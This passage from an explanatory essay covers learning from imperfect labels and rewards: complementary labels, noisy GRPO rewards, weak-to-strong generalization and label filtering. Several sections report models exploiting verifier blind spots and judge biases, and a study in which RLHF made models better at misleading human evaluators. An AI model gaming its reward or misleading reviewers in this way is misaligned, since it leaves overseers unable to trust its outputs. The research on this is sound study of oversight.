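Untrained people do make such mistakes, even on easy tasks. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed Mechanical Turk workers small photographs, each with four randomly chosen labels, and asked them to pick any label that was wrong. In four datasets, between 2.8% and 5.2% of the picks were the right label. These error rates are less impressive than they look, because with ten classes someone who picks at random makes this mistake only 10% of the time.

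A classifier trained on the workers' labels for ten classes of photograph reached at most 38% accuracy. The best accuracy was 64% with simulated labels that were free of mistakes and evenly spread, and 83% with true labels. Wang and colleagues traced most of the gap between 38% and 64% to the workers' mistakes. The 38% overstates what the workers' labels can achieve alone, because the researchers used true labels to choose the training settings. When they used only complementary labels to choose the settings, the same method reached 36% at best.

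The workers also favoured certain labels, such as "airplane" and "automobile". In *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) give the example of someone who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs and therefore rules out "monkey" for a picture of a meerkat. They correct for this bias with a table of how often annotators rule out each class given the true class, much like a confusion matrix.

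Such a bias can even be useful. Ruling out one of 100 classes gives very little information, and methods that assume evenly spread labels typically reach only 5% to 7% accuracy with that many classes. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) grouped similar images and then offered the annotator the same four options for every image in a group. Accuracy rose to 46%. The annotator was a vision-language model, though, and a pretrained network grouped the images, so part of the gain probably comes from that network's pretraining.

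For questions beyond their knowledge, untrained people can't do what the cardiologist does. They may still be able to rule out a negative probability, an answer in the wrong units, or an option that contradicts the question, but a capable model is least likely to choose those options. Suppose each question has one absurd option and two plausible wrong ones, and annotators can rule out only the absurd one. A model that never chooses the absurd option has an avoidance rate of 100%, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100% even if the model picks a plausible wrong option every time.

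If the developer picks an option at random and asks "Can you rule this out?", annotators will answer "I don't know" about the plausible options, so the labels will still cover only the absurd ones. To correct for this, the developer would have to know how often annotators can rule out a plausible wrong option, and measuring that requires questions with known answers.

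## Using precise but incomplete labels as rewards

A flaw detector learns from a fixed set of answers, but in reinforcement learning a model writes new answers throughout training. Each label becomes a reward, such as 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for a flagged one. The standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. It makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable. The updated model writes the next batch, so the labels also change which answers the annotators will see. If annotators miss a type of flaw, the model may produce more of it, and their recall drops even though they work as before.

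Using people's labels directly as rewards takes more labels than people can usually provide. Each training run on simple arithmetic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) needed verdicts on about 128,000 answers. Developers therefore tend to train a flaw detector or a reward model on people's labels and use its verdicts as rewards. The trained model may average out the annotators' random errors, but its own errors are systematic because they depend on the answer's features. In most research on noisy rewards, a program or a language model checks the answers.

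### The signal left by random errors

Suppose for now that all errors are random. Let m be the share of flawed answers that pass, and f the share of sound answers that the annotator flags. If s is 1 for a sound answer and 0 for a flawed one, then

average reward = m + (1 − m − f) s

For the annotator who flags 30% of flawed answers and 1% of sound ones, m is 0.70 and f is 0.01. A sound answer earns 0.99 on average and a flawed one earns 0.70. GRPO uses only the differences between rewards, so the constant m cancels out and the factor in brackets remains:

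1 − m − f = 1 − 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.29

In a group of eight answers, two of them flawed, true labels give an average reward of 0.75. Each sound answer is therefore 0.25 above the average, and each flawed answer is 0.75 below it. With the annotator's labels, the expected differences shrink to 0.0725 and 0.2175, which is 29% of their full size. This factor is r − f, which also compresses a classifier's predictions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the linear relationship behind this reduction.

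GRPO usually also divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the factor is then no longer exact. When 20% of answers are flawed, the standard deviation is 0.40 with true labels and about 0.25 with the annotator's. Dividing by the smaller value raises the signal from 29% to 46% of its full strength, but also increases the random variation. The benefit fades as the model improves: when 1% of answers are flawed, only 23% of the flags are right, and the signal is down to 26% of its full strength.

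Many groups of answers give GRPO no training signal because every answer gets the same reward. If each of eight answers has a 20% chance of being flawed, the annotator flags none of them 57% of the time. With true labels, all eight would get the same reward only 17% of the time.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out the long-run effect of this factor in *Rate or Fate?*. If the factor is positive, the share of flawed answers falls towards zero. If it is zero, the share has no consistent trend, and if it is negative, the share rises until flawed answers dominate. Random noise would therefore slow training without changing the end result, as long as the factor stays positive. They estimate that halving the factor roughly doubles the number of training steps needed, so a factor of 0.29 requires about 3.4 times as many steps as a factor of 1.

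The result has limits even when errors are random. The model must sometimes answer correctly, or training has nothing to reinforce. Developers also often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, some flawed answers remain after training, and more remain when the signal is weaker.

### How much noise training tolerates

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that was learning to write Python programs. They ran tests on each program to get a verdict, then changed some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first try. The table shows its results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

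| Flawed programs that pass | Sound programs flagged | Factor | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The fourth row closely matches the annotator from the 1,000-answer example. Training on labels like these gained 1.8 points, compared with 8 points for perfect labels. Because every run stopped at the same step, the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

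The third and fourth rows have the same factor, 0.3, but missing flaws did more harm than rejecting sound programs. The standard deviation of the rewards may explain this. At the start, 87% of the programs were wrong, and dividing the factor by the standard deviation gives about 1.6 for rejecting sound programs (the third row) and 0.7 for missing flaws (the fourth). For a model that is already right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.7 and 1.3, so missing flaws should then do less harm than rejecting sound programs.

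*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found more tolerance for errors in a larger model, Qwen3 8B, trained on basic Python problems. The experiments sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers at once. With true results, the average score late in training was 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, reversing 30% lowered it by two points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. These estimates are quite uncertain because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting. At 20%, for example, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

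Reversing every result in a group still separates the right answers from the wrong ones but rewards the wrong ones, and the correctly labelled groups outweigh the reversed groups. Reversing the results of individual answers mixes right and wrong answers together. At a rate of 10%, this lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so mistakes could average out over repeated visits, whereas errors from a persistent blind spot would not.

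Models also differ in how well they tolerate reversed rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the factor of 0.4 at that rate implies only slow learning.

The results for Qwen models need particular caution. In another study in the survey, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete more than half of them when given the first 60% of the text. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model.

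A developer who knows m and f can correct the rewards in much the same way as a classifier's loss. Under one of Cai and colleagues' two corrections, an answer this annotator passes gets a reward of 1.03 and one they flag gets −2.41, so sound answers average 1 and flawed ones average 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction, so Cai and colleagues leave the normalisation out. The correction restores the size of the signal but adds no information, so it amplifies the random variation as well.

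### Flaws that the annotator never flags

Now suppose the annotator cannot follow algebra. Of the model's answers, 80% are sound, 6% have flaws that the annotator always sees, and 14% have algebra mistakes that the annotator never sees. We ignore false flags for now.

Training makes the visibly flawed answers less probable until they disappear. If the other answers become proportionally more probable, the share of sound answers rises from 80% to 85.1%, and the remaining 14/94 = 14.9% are flawed. Every answer now passes, so all the rewards in a group are equal and the reward no longer reduces the share of flawed answers. The annotator's recall has fallen from 30% to zero and the factor from 0.30 to zero, so measurements of either from before training would be badly out of date.

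The other answers may not become more likely in proportion. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of answer to a question earn the same reward, GRPO tends to converge on the one that was most common at the start. If the most common passing answer was wrong, training could make it the only answer the model gives to that question.

The outcome is worse if answers with hidden flaws look better to the annotator than sound answers. The annotator might flag 1% of sound answers, perhaps because they include some caveats, and none of the confident answers with algebra mistakes. The factor between these two groups is then −0.01. If each round of training raises the odds of a hidden flaw, relative to a sound answer, by 5%, the share of flawed answers grows from 14.9% to two thirds after 50 rounds and to 96% after 100. Meanwhile, the pass rate rises towards 100%, so the model appears to keep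 improving when judged by the annotator's labels.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied this kind of failure in sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could check every answer exactly. They started with a perfect checker and added one type of error at a time. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on new questions after training, up from 20.6% before.

| The checker's errors | Accuracy |
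|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Flags a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Flags correct answers in a common format | 85.2% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% |
| Passes any answer with a certain word, which fits well with correct working | 64.3% |
| Passes any answer with a certain word, which goes with a bad way of working | 0.6% |

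Random errors mostly delayed training, although a second model, OLMo3-7B, ended at 80.0% instead of 93.5% when half its correct answers were randomly marked wrong. Systematically marking certain correct answers wrong also mostly caused delays, because the model could change its format and still be right. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed training until the model found ways around the rule.

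Labels that systematically missed certain errors did lasting damage. When near misses passed, the model learned to produce them, and by about step 50 almost every wrong answer passed, which left nothing to compare, so progress stopped. The two rules about words had such different results because one word fitted into otherwise correct solutions, while the other led the model towards a way of working that produced wrong answers. Training reinforced that way of working until the model could hardly solve anything.

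To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. They measured how common each phrase was in the model's answers before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they were linked to worse answers and to a plateau if they were linked to better ones. Rare phrases linked to worse answers mostly disappeared and did no harm.

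The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the quality of the trained models. In one test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number passed fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it were worse. A developer who measures recall before training should also check whether the missed flaws share a feature that the model could easily produce more often.

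The model can't exploit some blind spots. If annotators can't judge chemistry, for example, the model can't make users ask more chemistry questions, though it also learns nothing about chemistry from the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that when Python programs were rewarded for passing incomplete tests, the wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 training steps. But when a language model judged mathematics answers, five of ten training runs collapsed because the model being trained found answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

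Occasional true labels help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued kept improving, but more slowly. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers.

Making the error less predictable also helped. The rule that had caused collapse no longer led to complete collapse when the checker applied it only 80% of the time, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting it. This suggests that several annotators with different blind spots could help if the developer assigns them to answers at random, because a flaw that one annotator always misses would sometimes reach another who can see it. None of these studies tested this with people, and it would not help with flaws that all the annotators miss.

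### When people judge the answers

In the best-known human experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Some answers were about a long text and others were computer programs. The answers came from small models of the time, before and after reinforcement learning.

Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and by 18 points for the programs. People caught a smaller share of the flaws because the answers had changed. The training reward didn't come from these people's verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model would adapt to a particular group of annotators. People also had limited time, and someone with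 an hour would catch more.

Later studies have mostly used language models as judges, and some found the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak model judged medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly counted as met during training, the share it got wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In another study, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, and the models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps.

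*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of this argument about AI systems that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the AI does not intend to deceive. In the algebra example, the annotator could not see 70% of the flaws before training and could not see any of the remaining flaws afterwards, because training had removed the visible ones.

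Bowkis and colleagues make their argument without experimental evidence, and it is stronger for some tasks than for others. They accept that many mistakes by current models are still fairly easy to catch. They expect the problem to be worst where human judgement is systematically wrong and nobody can check the result another way. They add that a model's mistakes may not resemble human ones, so experience in reviewing people's work may be poor preparation for finding them.

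### Learning only from flags

If flags are reliable and passes are not, a developer can put nearly all the weight on the flags. Cai and colleagues' second correction does this when false flags are rare. It gives each flagged answer a weight of f − 1 and each passing answer a weight of f, where f is the fraction of sound answers that the annotator flags. For the annotator in the 1,000-answer example, these weights are −0.99 and 0.01, so the average weight is 0 for sound answers and −0.29 for flawed ones. The developer needs to know f but not the annotator's recall, which is much harder to measure.

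Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, went a step further and gave passing answers no reward at all. Their method, NOPO, treats a pass as "unlabelled" and only makes flagged answers less probable. The loss for a flagged answer is

loss = (2/β) log(1 + exp(β d))

where d is the answer's log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the original one. The strength of the push against the answer is the slope of this loss:

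push = 2 / (1 + exp(−β d))

At the start, d is 0 and the push is 1. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so once the log-probability has fallen by 20, the push is down to 0.24. Training therefore pushes less against answers that the model has already become unlikely to give. The loss comes from research on making models forget unwanted material.

Making an answer less probable makes others more probable, but doesn't determine which ones, and they may be just as bad. NOPO therefore multiplies the push against each flagged answer by the share of answers in the group that passed. If the checker flags 4 of 16 answers, each push has a weight of 0.75, for a total of 3. If it flags 12, each has a weight of 0.25, and the total is again 3. If it flags all 16, the weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, because none of its answers looks like a better alternative.

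By contrast, when 4 of the 16 answers in the same group are flagged, GRPO gives each flagged answer a score of −1.73 and each passing answer a score of +0.58, even if the passing answer has a hidden flaw.

Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The programming tasks came with a few public tests, and a program that fails any of them is certainly wrong. For logic puzzles, a program checked the format and some basic rules. For olympiad mathematics, the model looked for errors in its own solutions, and 96% to 97% of its flags were right. The table shows each checker's recall and NOPO's lead over GRPO in the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct.

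| Task | Recall (4B, 8B) | NOPO's lead, 4B | NOPO's lead, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (CodeContests) | 91%, 91% | +6.7 | +5.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 89%, 88% | +3.4 | +5.7 |
| Programming (TACO) | 88%, 83% | +3.6 | +3.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 35%, 56% | +5.0 | +5.6 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 13%, 9% | +0.9 | −0.5 |

Where the checker caught only 9% to 13% of wrong solutions, the gain was small for the smaller model, and the larger one did slightly better with GRPO. Xu and colleagues attribute this to having too few flags to learn from. On the logic puzzles, however, a recall of 35% was enough for a five-point lead. That recall is close to the annotator's 30% in the 1,000-answer example, but the puzzle checker never flagged a sound answer.

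Scoring models over many attempts favours NOPO. On CodeContests, the 4B model's first answer was correct 25.0% of the time before training, 37.2% after GRPO and only 26.9% after NOPO. NOPO was ahead with eight or more attempts, and with 512 it solved 67.0% of the problems, compared with 48.5% for GRPO. NOPO preserves more variety in the model's answers, which helps only if someone can pick out the correct one. Untrained annotators who miss most flaws would struggle to do that.

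In the main comparison, the models were trained and tested on the same problems, though they never had access to the full answer key. NOPO also improved performance on new problems. After training with NOPO on CodeContests, the 4B model averaged 29.5% on three other programming tests, compared with 23.7% before training and 23.3% after training with GRPO. Among CodeContests programs that passed, NOPO lowered the share that were wrong from 20.7% to 16.6%, while GRPO raised it.

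However, NOPO can't identify hidden flaws. In the algebra example, it would lower the probability of the 6% of answers that are visibly flawed and leave the rest alone, so about 14.9% of the remaining answers would still be flawed. Its advantage over GRPO is that it doesn't directly reward the algebra mistakes.

All the checkers in these experiments were programs or models, not people. The mathematics checker was told to reject a solution only for a specific error that changes the answer, and to pass it when in doubt, which would also be a suitable instruction for people. Human flags may still be much less precise, as with the crowd workers who were right about only 47% of the errors they marked in hotel summaries. False flags matter more for a method that learns only from flags, and they make up a growing share of all flags as the model improves.

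## Supervising models on tasks the annotators cannot check

An annotator who cannot follow algebra will not supply examples of algebra mistakes, however a developer combines or reweights the labels. But the model in training may already know a lot of algebra. The hope is that a model trained on labels for answers people can judge will learn that its job is to report flaws, and will then also report flaws in answers people cannot judge. The labels would only have to teach the model what task to perform, not how to do algebra.

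A model trained on these labels could learn to predict which answers the annotator would flag instead of which answers are flawed. In the 1,000-answer example, the annotator flags 60 visible flaws and 8 sound answers and misses all 140 algebra mistakes. If the developer treats unflagged answers as sound, a model that reports every real flaw contradicts 148 labels. A model that reports every flaw except the algebra mistakes contradicts only 8, so training favours the second model.

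Now suppose the annotator clicks "unsure" on the 350 answers that contain algebra, and the developer leaves them out. Both models then contradict the same 8 labels, so training no longer favors the wrong concept, but it doesn't favor the right one either. What the model learns depends on which concept is easier for it to learn.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this hope into an experiment by putting a small model in the annotator's place. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new items, and trained a much larger pretrained model on the results. If the larger model (the student) becomes more accurate than the small one (the supervisor), that is weak-to-strong generalization. They also trained the larger model on true labels to get a ceiling, and measured how much of the distance to it the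 student covered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family and differed in computing power by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

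| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A term that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were closer in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

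The last task most resembles the annotators' work in the earlier sections, and it had the worst results. Training on the text of the answers added 10 to 20 points on this task.

The confidence term changes the student's target to an average of the supervisor's label and the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. If the supervisor gives a 30% chance of a flaw and the student's prediction rounds to "flawed", the target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 65%. This lets the student keep a prediction that conflicts with the supervisor's label, but it also preserves the student's confident mistakes. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

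More training on the same kind of labels can make the student less accurate. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference task rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap on that task and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that point requires true labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student given plain training should imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

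### When a student corrects its labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation of why a student model can do better than the labels it learns from, even when the errors in those labels aren't random. The explanation depends on the similarity between items and the student's tendency to treat similar items alike.

Suppose ten flawed answers are close variations on one another, and the annotator has labelled seven of them "flawed" and three "sound". A student that gives all ten the same label must either call them "flawed", contradicting the three wrong labels, or call them "sound", contradicting the seven correct ones. Training favours contradicting fewer labels, so the student learns to call all ten "flawed" and corrects the annotator's three mistakes.

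For this to work in general, the wrongly labelled items must have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Neighbours might be paraphrases of each other, or items that lie close together in a model's internal representation. Lang and colleagues call the condition expansion. Among items with the same true label, take any sufficiently large set U of correctly labelled ones. Expansion with constant c means that

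(share of wrongly labelled items with a neighbour in U) > c × (share of correctly labelled items in U)

With c = 0.8, for example, any half of the correctly labelled items must have neighbours among more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theory requires this only for sets that the student could produce by being right on some items and wrong on others.

Let a be the share of wrong labels among items with a given true label, and d the share of those items' labels that the student contradicts. If the student always treats neighbours alike, and d is not too large, then

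student's error ≤ d + a(1 − 1.5c)

With 20% wrong labels, c = 0.8 and a student that contradicts 20% of the labels, the student's error is at most 16%, which is lower than the labels' error. With c = 0.4 the limit is 28%, so the theory does not guarantee an improvement. Real students don't treat all neighbours alike, but a version of the result holds for students that give most items the same label as most of those items' neighbours.

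The same idea covers items without any label, the gap left open by the earlier work on labelling rules. Here the unlabelled items need neighbours among the correctly labelled ones, and in roughly the right proportion among the wrongly labelled ones too. For a consistent student,

error on unlabelled items ≤ (d − ca) / (c(1 − 2a))

provided that expansion holds even for small sets. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the student contradicts 12% of them, the limit is 6% for c = 0.8 and 38% for c = 0.3. For c = 0.1 the theorem no longer applies.

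Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a crude rule. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. The student was a simple classifier that used a language model's representation of each review. The table shows its worst result in five runs.

| True label | Wrong labels from the rule | Measured c | Student's error where the rule gave a label | Student's error where it gave none |
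|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones, as the measured expansion suggested. It did much better than guessing on reviews with neither word. These results come from one dataset and one rule, and the heuristic for measuring c may miss the worst case.

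### What a blind spot does to the theory

The annotator in the 1,000-answer example violates the theory's assumptions even before similarity is considered. Lang and colleagues assume that, for each true label, fewer than half of the annotator's labels are wrong. If every unflagged answer counts as sound, 70% of the flawed answers are labelled wrongly. An inattentive annotator flags about three of ten variations on a flawed answer, and a student model that treats the variations alike will classify all ten as sound. Lowering the classifier's cut-off corrects this if the misses are random, but the labels can't be used to correct it if they are systematic.

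Leaving out the answers that the annotator can't judge solves that problem, because hardly any of the remaining labels are wrong. The annotator falsely flags only 8 of the 590 sound answers without algebra and misses none of the 60 flawed ones. But the 140 algebra mistakes must now have neighbours among the 60 labelled flaws. Paraphrasing an answer with an algebra mistake only produces another answer with an algebra mistake, which the annotator can't judge either. If neighbours are paraphrases, c is zero and there is no guarantee.

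Neighbours in the model's internal representation may be more favourable. A capable model may represent a wrong date and a wrong equation similarly, as false statements. Or it may mainly represent the topic, so that an algebra mistake lies close to correct algebra and far from a wrong date. The hope stated at the beginning of this section depends on the first possibility. The developer can't use the annotator's labels to check whether that possibility holds, because measuring expansion requires true labels for the items in question.

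A partial blind spot is less serious. Annotators who can follow simple equations can flag some algebra mistakes. These may be similar to slightly harder ones, so a student model trained on them could label the slightly harder problems. The chess results give this some support, since intermediate models helped there, but they helped little on the language datasets and not at all on the preference task.

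Other theoretical results are less encouraging. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses the case where the model's prior knowledge and the weak labels are both biased. Training on a mixture of the two does not in general converge on the right answer, however much data there is.

### Keeping only the labels worth trusting

A developer can try to remove wrong labels before training rather than rely on the student to correct them. The cut statistic does this for labelling rules by comparing each item with its neighbours. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead uses the internal state of the supervisor, a small language model, as it finishes an answer. A small network takes this state as input and predicts whether the answer is right. The developer trains the network on a dataset with true labels, applies it to a different dataset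 without them, and trains the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

For general knowledge, the network learned from one collection of multiple-choice questions and then selected labels from five others. About 98% of the labels it kept were correct. These are the average scores of some of the students, all trained on the same number of examples:

| Student (supervisor's accuracy) | Untrained | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
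|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B (43.1%) | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B (43.1%) | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (52.6%) | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B (52.6%) | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Trusted labels were statistically level with true labels in five of the eight combinations of supervisor and student, and better in one. In mathematics, they produced 89% to 92% of the improvement that true labels did.

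The table also shows that the usual measure can overstate what weak labels contribute. Plain training on weak labels raised OLMo2-7B's score from 65.1 to 69.3, about half of the improvement available from true labels. Under Burns and colleagues' formula, which starts from the supervisor's score of 43.1, the student recovered 85% of the gap, but it would have recovered 72% with no training. To measure what the labels contributed, developers should compare the student with its own untrained score.

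In chess, some students did better with trusted labels than with true ones. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of the puzzles after training on trusted labels, compared with 39.9% after training on true labels for randomly chosen puzzles. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the score was 43.6%. The selected puzzles were easier than average, and some of the moves counted as wrong were as good as the official solution or better. The method worked much less well with the OLMo2 models, where the 7B student scored 41.2% with trusted labels and 52.9% with true ones.

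Two obstacles make this method hard to apply to untrained annotators. First, the network has to learn from tasks with known answers, and it became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Second, people have no internal state that a developer can record. A developer could try response times, stated confidence or the content of the item instead, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Even a perfect filter would only remove the annotator's labels on algebra, so the student would again have to extend the concept by itself.

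Their rule for choosing how many labels to keep does carry over to people. It needs a small sample of true labels from the new task. If n of the sampled items score above some threshold and a share e of their labels are wrong, then with 95% confidence the true share of wrong labels above that threshold is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

If 5% of 1,000 sampled items are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is 8.9%. With 500 items, it is 10.5%. A developer who can accept 10% wrong labels therefore needs the larger sample or a stricter threshold. In one test, a limit of 10% left 16% of the labels.

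The student can also learn from its own answers instead of the supervisor's labels on some questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter student to predict the probability that it could answer a question correctly. When that probability was above 80%, the student learned from its own answer. Otherwise, it learned from the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The accuracies with GPT-2, a 2019 model, as the supervisor were as follows:

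| Training | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| All weak labels | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| With confidence term | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Selective | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| True labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Selective training was best on all three, but it recovered only 15% of the gap on the reading questions, where the confidence term made the student worse than its supervisor. The student was trained with true labels from other datasets to identify which examples it can label correctly, so this method also depends on true labels. It also removes a safeguard, because the annotator's correct label no longer counts when the model is confidently wrong.

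### Why accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value

All these methods try to find the most accurate labels. But Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that this can be the wrong goal, because a student inherits only the part of its supervisor's errors that it can learn.

Their main case is a student that fits the labels as closely as it can with a fixed set of features, with errors measured by their squares. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that those features can express and a part that they can't:

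student's error = (error it would have with true labels) + (learnable part of the supervisor's error)

Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 5, of which only 1 is learnable, and another has a squared error of 3, all of it learnable. The second supervisor is more accurate, but its student learns three times as much error.

The same holds for flags. The inattentive annotator is no more accurate than the one who cannot follow algebra, but a student model can easily learn never to flag algebra, while it can't learn random oversights because it can't predict them.

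Li and Cai also show that no number of unlabelled items is enough to determine which supervisor is better for a given student. They construct two situations in which every observable quantity is the same, but a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one and worse in the other. A modest number of true labels is enough to choose well. The expected loss from choosing imperfect weights for m supervisors shrinks at least as fast as (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of true labels, and doesn't grow with the size of the student. For a developer with three groups of annotators, this suggests training a student on each group's labels and comparing the students on a small audited set, instead of comparing the groups' own accuracy.

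The proofs cover only squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, so they do not apply to ordinary fine-tuning of a large network. All the experiments use artificial data. In one of them, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai do not establish how often accuracy and value to the student diverge in practice.

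The result suggests that the most accurate weak supervisor may not be the one with the least harmful errors. This casts doubt on the approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), where a student learns during training how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. The student typically gives the most weight to the most accurate one, without information about which one that is.

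### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Every method so far works better with some true labels, so the developer has to decide how to divide the budget between good labels and weak ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off by pricing a good label at one unit and a weak one at a tenth of that. A very small model supplied the weak labels, and the student, Llama-3 8B, trained first on those and then on the good ones. The table shows the best division they found for each budget, averaged over three datasets.

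| Budget | Share of labels that are weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A developer with a small budget should spend it all on weak labels, because the few good labels it could afford would not be enough to train on. With a large budget, it should buy only good labels, and in between, a mixture is best. At a budget of 257, nine in ten labels in the best mixture are weak, but they are so cheap that roughly half the money still goes to good ones.

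Label quality matters more relative to quantity as models get stronger. On a test of general knowledge, up to 1,024 good labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples. The developer of a current model may therefore get more from a few dozen expert labels than from thousands of cheap ones, as long as an expert can supply them. Nobody can supply good labels for a task that nobody can verify.

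Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the items the student was least certain about after the first stage. At a budget of 257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the variation between runs. The method could backfire if the annotators have a blind spot. A student that has learned from hundreds of examples that algebra answers are sound will be certain about them, so the expert would never see an algebra answer unless the developer also sent some answers at random.

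### Labels from the model itself

If the model already has the concept, the developer could try leaving out the annotators altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a study led from Anthropic, had pretrained models generate their own training labels. Their method searches for a set of labels in which each one is easy for the model to predict from all the others:

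score = w × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given the rest) − (number of contradictions)

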